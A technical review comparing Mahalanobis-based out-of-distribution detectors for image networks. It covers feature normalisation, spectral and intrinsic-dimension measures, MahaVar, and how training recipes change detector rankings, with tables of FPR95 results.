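They took 22 vision transformers with different pretraining, fitted the detector to each network's ImageNet training features, and measured FPR95 on the five OOD datasets that Müller and Hein had used. For some networks, the last stage of training used the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Others were trained only with the labels of the larger ImageNet-21K, or with no labels. The table gives average FPR95s in percent for seven of the networks. BEiTv2 and EVA02 are first trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

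| Network | Last labels used in training | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 53.2 | 39.8 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 35.7 | 37.6 |
| BEiTv2 | ImageNet-21K | 43.6 | 33.1 |
| BEiTv2 | ImageNet | 40.2 | 39.1 |
| EVA02 | ImageNet-21K | 56.5 | 36.7 |
| EVA02 | ImageNet | 40.8 | 40.3 |
| DINOv2 | None | 33.8 | 41.4 |

With the ordinary score, the network fine-tuned on ImageNet does better in all three pairs. With the relative score, the order reverses for BEiTv2 and EVA02, so the choice of network for OOD detection can depend on the score. The large gains from the relative score on networks without ImageNet fine-tuning agree with what Ren and colleagues found for pretrained features in 2021. DINOv2 is an exception and did 7.6 points worse with the relative score.

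Classification accuracy was a poor guide to how well the Mahalanobis score worked. With that score, the ViT-B fine-tuned on ImageNet, which had 78.5% accuracy, had a slightly lower FPR95 than a DeiT3-L with 85.7% accuracy.

### Which directions separate OOD inputs

Janiak and colleagues also split the score by eigenvector, as Kamoi and Kobayashi had done in 2020. For direction $j$, they measured how much more OOD inputs contribute to the squared distance than ID inputs do:

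$$S_j = \frac{1}{\lambda_j}\left(\mathbb E_{\text{OOD}}\big[(u_j^\top(z-\hat\mu_c))^2\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{ID}}\big[(u_j^\top(z-\hat\mu_c))^2\big]\right),$$

where $c$ is the class nearest to each input. The sum of all the $S_j$ is the gap between the average squared distances of the two groups. They then recomputed FPR95 using only the first $K$ directions, which have the most variance, or only the last $K$.

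Some networks came close to their best FPR95 with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. The ViT-B with ImageNet-21K labels only did best when the detector relied mainly on low-variance directions. The 2020 experiments with SVHN had shown a similar pattern, but on much easier OOD images.

In contrast, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* improved detection in 50 of 64 comparisons by removing low-variance directions from the features of VGG-13, a convolutional network, before computing the Mahalanobis score. No general rule about whether to keep the high-variance or low-variance directions would therefore suit both networks.

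A large average gap does not guarantee a low FPR95 either, because the spread of the ID distances matters as much as the gap. The BEiTv2 fine-tuned on ImageNet had larger values of $S_j$ in many directions than the one with ImageNet-21K labels, yet its FPR95 on NINCO was higher, at 50.6% against 47.5%.

Suppose the squared distances on two networks are roughly normally distributed, and the ID distances average 768 on both. On the first network, the ID standard deviation is 39, as it would be for Gaussian classes with 768 features, and the OOD distances average 900 with a standard deviation of 60. The FPR95 is then about 13%. On the second network, the OOD distances average 1,000, but the ID and OOD standard deviations are both 150. The FPR95 is then about 54%, even though the gap between the ID and OOD averages is much larger.

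### Local dimension and the slope of the spectrum

Janiak and colleagues correlated FPR95 with more than a dozen measures of the ID features to find out what distinguishes the better networks. The relative score depended most on the spread within classes, while the marginal score depended most on the overall covariance and the spread of the class means. The ordinary Mahalanobis score fell in between. Two measures together predicted the results of all three scores.

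The first is local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data extend around a typical point. Let $r_j$ be the distance from a feature vector to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. The estimate is

$$m = -\left[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1},$$

with $k=50$, averaged over the dataset. If the points near $z$ spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the number within distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^m$. The average of $-\ln(r_j/r_k)$ is then about $1/m$, so inverting it recovers the dimension. Points along a curve give a value near 1 and points on a surface a value near 2, however many coordinates the feature vectors have.

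The second measure describes how quickly the variances within classes fall from the largest to the smallest. It comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the eigenvalues of the shared covariance:

$$\ln\lambda_j \approx a + s\,j .$$

The slope $s$ is negative, and a steeper spectrum has a larger $|s|$. With 768 features, the fitted variance in the first direction is about 46 times that in the last when $|s|=0.005$, and about 2,100 times when $|s|=0.01$.

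Networks with a lower product $m|s|$ had a lower FPR95, with a correlation of about 0.85. Janiak and colleagues report it as about −0.85 in their conference slides because they use $s$, which is negative, instead of $|s|$. Rescaling all the features by one factor changes neither $m$ nor $s$, so the overall size of the classes cannot explain the result.

### Why the product might predict FPR95

Janiak and colleagues first describe the product as a trade-off. The detector needs compact classes if the data extend in few directions locally, but looser classes are good enough if they extend in many, because an OOD input then has more ways to stand out. They treat a steep spectrum as a sign of compact classes. This explains how the two quantities could compensate for each other, but not why a lower product is better. For a given local dimension, the correlation links better detection to a flatter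 spectrum, which by this account means looser classes.

Their second explanation fits the correlation better. Write $\delta = z-\hat\mu_c$ for the displacement from the class mean, and $p_j$ for the share of its squared length that lies along eigenvector $u_j$. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then a product of two factors:

$$D_c^2(z)=\|\delta\|^2\,W(z),\qquad W(z)=\sum_{j=1}^d\frac{p_j}{\lambda_j}.$$

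If the spectrum is steep, $W$ depends strongly on how a displacement divides between the directions. For example, if two directions have variances 1 and 0.01, an ID input whose displacement has length 1, with 1% of its squared length along the narrow direction, has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $0.99+1=1.99$. If 10% lies along that direction, the squared distance is $0.9+10=10.9$. If both variances were 1, the squared distance would be 1 in both cases. Large variation in this distance among ID inputs raises the threshold needed to accept 95% of them, so more OOD inputs fall below it.

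If the classes are Gaussian with the shared covariance, the squared distance follows the chi-squared law whatever the spectrum. Variation in $W$ and in the length of $\delta$ then partly cancel, so the squared distance has the same spread for a steep spectrum as for a flat one. Janiak and colleagues observed some cancellation in real networks, where displacements with a larger $W$ tended to be shorter. A steep spectrum can therefore make ID distances more variable than the chi-squared law predicts only if the features depart from the Gaussian model, or if test features spread differently from training features.

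Janiak and colleagues measure this variation as the variance of $\ln D_c^2$ over ID inputs. For Gaussian classes it would be about $2/d$, or 0.0026 with 768 features. They approximate it with a weighted sum of $\ln m$, $|s|$ and the curvature of the spectrum. Within each network, they correlated the approximation with the true variance as the scaling of the features changed. The median rank correlation was 0.54, but it varied widely between networks, with an interquartile range of 0.67. The fit is moderate even though they estimated the weights separately for each network from the values they were trying to match.

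### Dividing by a power of the norm

Janiak and colleagues used these measures to adjust the features of a trained network. They divided each feature vector by a power of its norm and refitted the detector:

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\|z\|^\beta}.$$

The vector keeps its direction, and its length becomes $\|z\|^{1-\beta}$. Setting $\beta=0$ leaves the features unchanged, and $\beta=1$ gives the full normalisation of Mahalanobis++. Other values reduce, increase or reverse the differences in length, as the two-vector example below shows.

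| $\beta$ | New length of a vector of length 10 | New length of a vector of length 20 | Ratio of second to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100 | 400 | 4 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 4.47 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Only the ratio affects the detector's scores.

The best value of $\beta$ varied widely between networks and OOD datasets, and a user cannot find it directly without OOD images. Janiak and colleagues therefore choose it from ID data alone. They compute $m|s|$ on held-out ImageNet training images for a series of $\beta$ values between −2 and 2. $m|s|$ usually has a peak or a trough within this range, and they choose the interior value of $\beta$ at which it is furthest from the average of its values at the two ends.

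For most networks, this rule selects the value with the highest product, even though across networks a lower product goes with better detection. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that comparing networks does not necessarily identify the best setting for a single network. The rule works somewhat better than fixed settings, but the correlation of 0.85 does not justify it.

The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over the five OOD datasets. Their main comparison uses the group of 12 networks, and the group of 21 includes those 12.

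| Score | 12 networks | 21 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, $\beta=0$ | 37.2 | 40.4 |
| Mahalanobis, $\beta=1$ | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| Mahalanobis, chosen $\beta$ | 35.3 | 37.2 |
| Relative, $\beta=0$ | 37.2 | 38.3 |
| Relative, $\beta=1$ | 36.1 | 37.5 |
| Relative, chosen $\beta$ | 35.8 | 37.3 |

Choosing $\beta$ lowered the ordinary score's average FPR95 on the 12 networks to 35.3%, from 36.0% with full normalisation ($\beta=1$). Most of the gain came from two networks, a ViT-B and a ViT-L with augreg pretraining on ImageNet-21K. Müller and Hein had already found that normalisation harms such networks. The rule lowered the FPR95 of each by 2.9 points compared with $\beta=1$, to about the level of their unnormalised features. On the other ten networks, the average gain was only 0.2 points. On one of the networks, a large EVA02, the rule gave an FPR95 of 40.2%, worse than both 37.0% with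 $\beta=0$ and 37.8% with $\beta=1$.

FPR95 fell more on near-OOD images (from 59.0% to 57.8%) than on far-OOD images (from 20.6% to 20.2%). The slides list three limitations. The study covers only vision networks with ImageNet as the ID dataset, the rule does not find the best $\beta$ for every dataset, and each network gets a single $\beta$ for all inputs.

### MahaVar on three networks

*MahaVar* keeps full normalisation and changes the score instead. With $\hat z = z/\|z\|$ and a weight $\alpha$ on the variance term described earlier, the score is

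$$S(x) = -\min_c D_c^2(\hat z)+\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\big[D_c^2(\hat z)\big].$$

The 2026 evaluation follows OpenOOD v1.5 and uses three ImageNet networks. The table shows FPR95 in percent, averaged over the five OOD datasets. SCALE, one of the competing detectors, multiplies each feature vector by a factor that depends on the share of its total activation in its largest entries, then computes a score from the logits.

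| Detector | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 68.1 | 65.7 | 65.4 |
| SCALE | 38.3 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| ViM | 57.7 | 55.8 | 50.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 83.9 | 56.3 | 48.4 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 45.1 | 48.3 | 48.9 |
| MahaVar | 41.3 | 44.5 | 48.4 |

MahaVar improved on Mahalanobis++ by almost 4 points on ResNet-50 and Swin-B, but hardly at all on ViT-B. The original Mahalanobis score did just as well on ViT-B, so neither normalisation nor the variance term improved FPR95 there. SCALE was the best detector on ResNet-50 but did worse than softmax on both transformers. In a further comparison, the newer detectors AdaSCALE, LTS and CADRef had slightly higher AUROCs than MahaVar on ResNet-50 but much lower ones on Swin-B and ViT-B.

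On CIFAR-100, MahaVar had the best average results of the 17 detectors in the main comparison, with an AUROC of 83.8% and an FPR95 of 68.0%, compared with 82.8% and 70.3% for Mahalanobis++. On CIFAR-10, MahaVar had a lower AUROC than nearest neighbours (91.1% against 91.8%), and several detectors based on logits had a lower FPR95 than MahaVar.

Unlike Mahalanobis++, MahaVar needs OOD images to set $\alpha$. For ImageNet, these images came from a separate part of OpenImage-O, one of the five test datasets. This may have helped MahaVar, but it probably does not account for the whole gain, because a variant that uses a ratio and has no $\alpha$ did slightly better on ResNet-50, with an FPR95 of 40.0%.

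The variance is a poor detector by itself, with an average AUROC of 59.9%, and works only as a correction to the distance. The correction does not depend on the Gaussian model, since it also raised the AUROC with Euclidean distances, from 87.4% to 88.0%. With Mahalanobis distances, the AUROC rose from 87.8% to 88.6%. Using the covariance matrix therefore added less than a point over Euclidean distances in these experiments. One possible reason is the ridge of 0.001, which can make the Mahalanobis distance nearly Euclidean on normalised features.

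### When the training recipe changes

SCALE's results show how much a ranking can depend on the architecture. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept the architecture and training data fixed to isolate the effect of training. They tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet using methods such as adversarial training, various kinds of data augmentation and contrastive learning. Their eight OOD test sets ranged from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

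In an analysis of variance, the type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of network and detector explained another 21%, more than the choice of detector (7%) or network (10%) alone. A detector that does well on one ResNet-50 may therefore do badly on another. SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks. Krumpl and colleagues found that it was best or nearly best on networks trained with the standard recipe, but that its results varied widely on the others.

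Higher accuracy helped detection only up to a point. The modern TorchVision 2 training recipe raised accuracy from 76.2% to 80.9%, but the average AUROC over all detectors and OOD datasets fell from 89.1% to 74.3%. The recipe includes MixUp and CutMix, which train the network on combinations of two images, and label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others.

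In the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*, TorchVision 2 training reduced the total variance of the features by about three quarters and their average norm by about two thirds, compared with standard training. The standard deviation of the norm fell by only a quarter, so the norms varied more than twice as much relative to their average. If Müller and Hein's explanation is right, this should harm the unnormalised Mahalanobis score and make normalisation more useful. *One Model, Many Behaviors* did not include Mahalanobis++, so it does not test this prediction.

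It does recommend distance-based detectors, such as the relative Mahalanobis score and nearest neighbours, for networks with strong regularisation, because these detectors do not depend on particular activation patterns. Four ViT-B networks trained in different ways showed the same contrast between detectors.

The training recipe may also explain why two papers report conflicting effects of normalisation on ResNet-50. In MahaVar's experiments, normalisation lowered the Mahalanobis score's average FPR95 from 83.9% to 45.1%, but in Müller and Hein's, it raised FPR95 from 49.5% to 52.0%. Both papers used the same OOD datasets, so the two networks were probably trained differently, although differences in implementation could also contribute.

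*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, the study that removed low-variance directions from VGG-13, first appeared in November 2025. It compared 22 scores on VGG-13 and a fine-tuned ViT, using four ID datasets of small images and three training methods. On VGG-13, scores from the logits did best on near-OOD data, while scores based on angles or distances to decision boundaries became more competitive on far-OOD data. On the ViT, most of the best scores measured how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data.

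Mahalanobis++ beat the original Mahalanobis score in 93% of the comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% of those on the ViT, but was rarely among the best scores on either. On ImageNet, it was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more than any other, while the original was best in 6%. Normalisation thus improved on the original score more consistently than it ranked among the best detectors.

The same study tested whether geometry could predict these rankings. It described each network by eight measures of neural collapse, such as how evenly the class means spread out and how closely they align with the class weights. Networks with similar measurements tended to have similar detector rankings, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. A model trained on the VGG-13 results then used the measurements to choose a shortlist of detectors for ResNet-18, a closely related network. The gap between the best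 detector on this shortlist and the best available was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the best fixed detector. But on 47 ImageNet networks, where Mahalanobis++ is most useful, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

### Gaussian fit or geometry

None of these studies compares a measure of Gaussian fit with the geometric measures on the same networks. From the available correlations, the geometric measures seem to predict detector performance better. The product $m|s|$ has a correlation of 0.85 with FPR95 across the networks of Janiak and colleagues, while Müller and Hein's measure of unequal class covariances had a correlation of only 0.16 across 11 networks. But the two studies used different networks and OOD datasets, and Müller and Hein's measure tests only whether the classes share a covariance, not whether each class is Gaussian.

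The figure of 0.85 is probably also too high. Janiak and colleagues chose the product after examining many measures on a small set of networks, several of which belong to the same families. A fair estimate would require testing the product on networks they did not use to choose it.

A more basic problem is that the product depends on the coordinates of the features, while the Mahalanobis score does not. Whitening the features with the shared covariance makes the within-class variances equal, so $|s|$ and the product become zero for every network. If a low product caused good detection, whitening would improve every detector, but it leaves the scores unchanged. The product can therefore at most indicate some other property that differs between networks.

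The variance of $\ln D_c^2$ over ID inputs does not have this problem, because it depends only on the distances. It is also a partial test of the Gaussian model, which predicts a value of about $2/d$ when the estimates are accurate. Janiak and colleagues calculated it to explain their geometric measures, but did not report how well it predicts FPR95 across networks.
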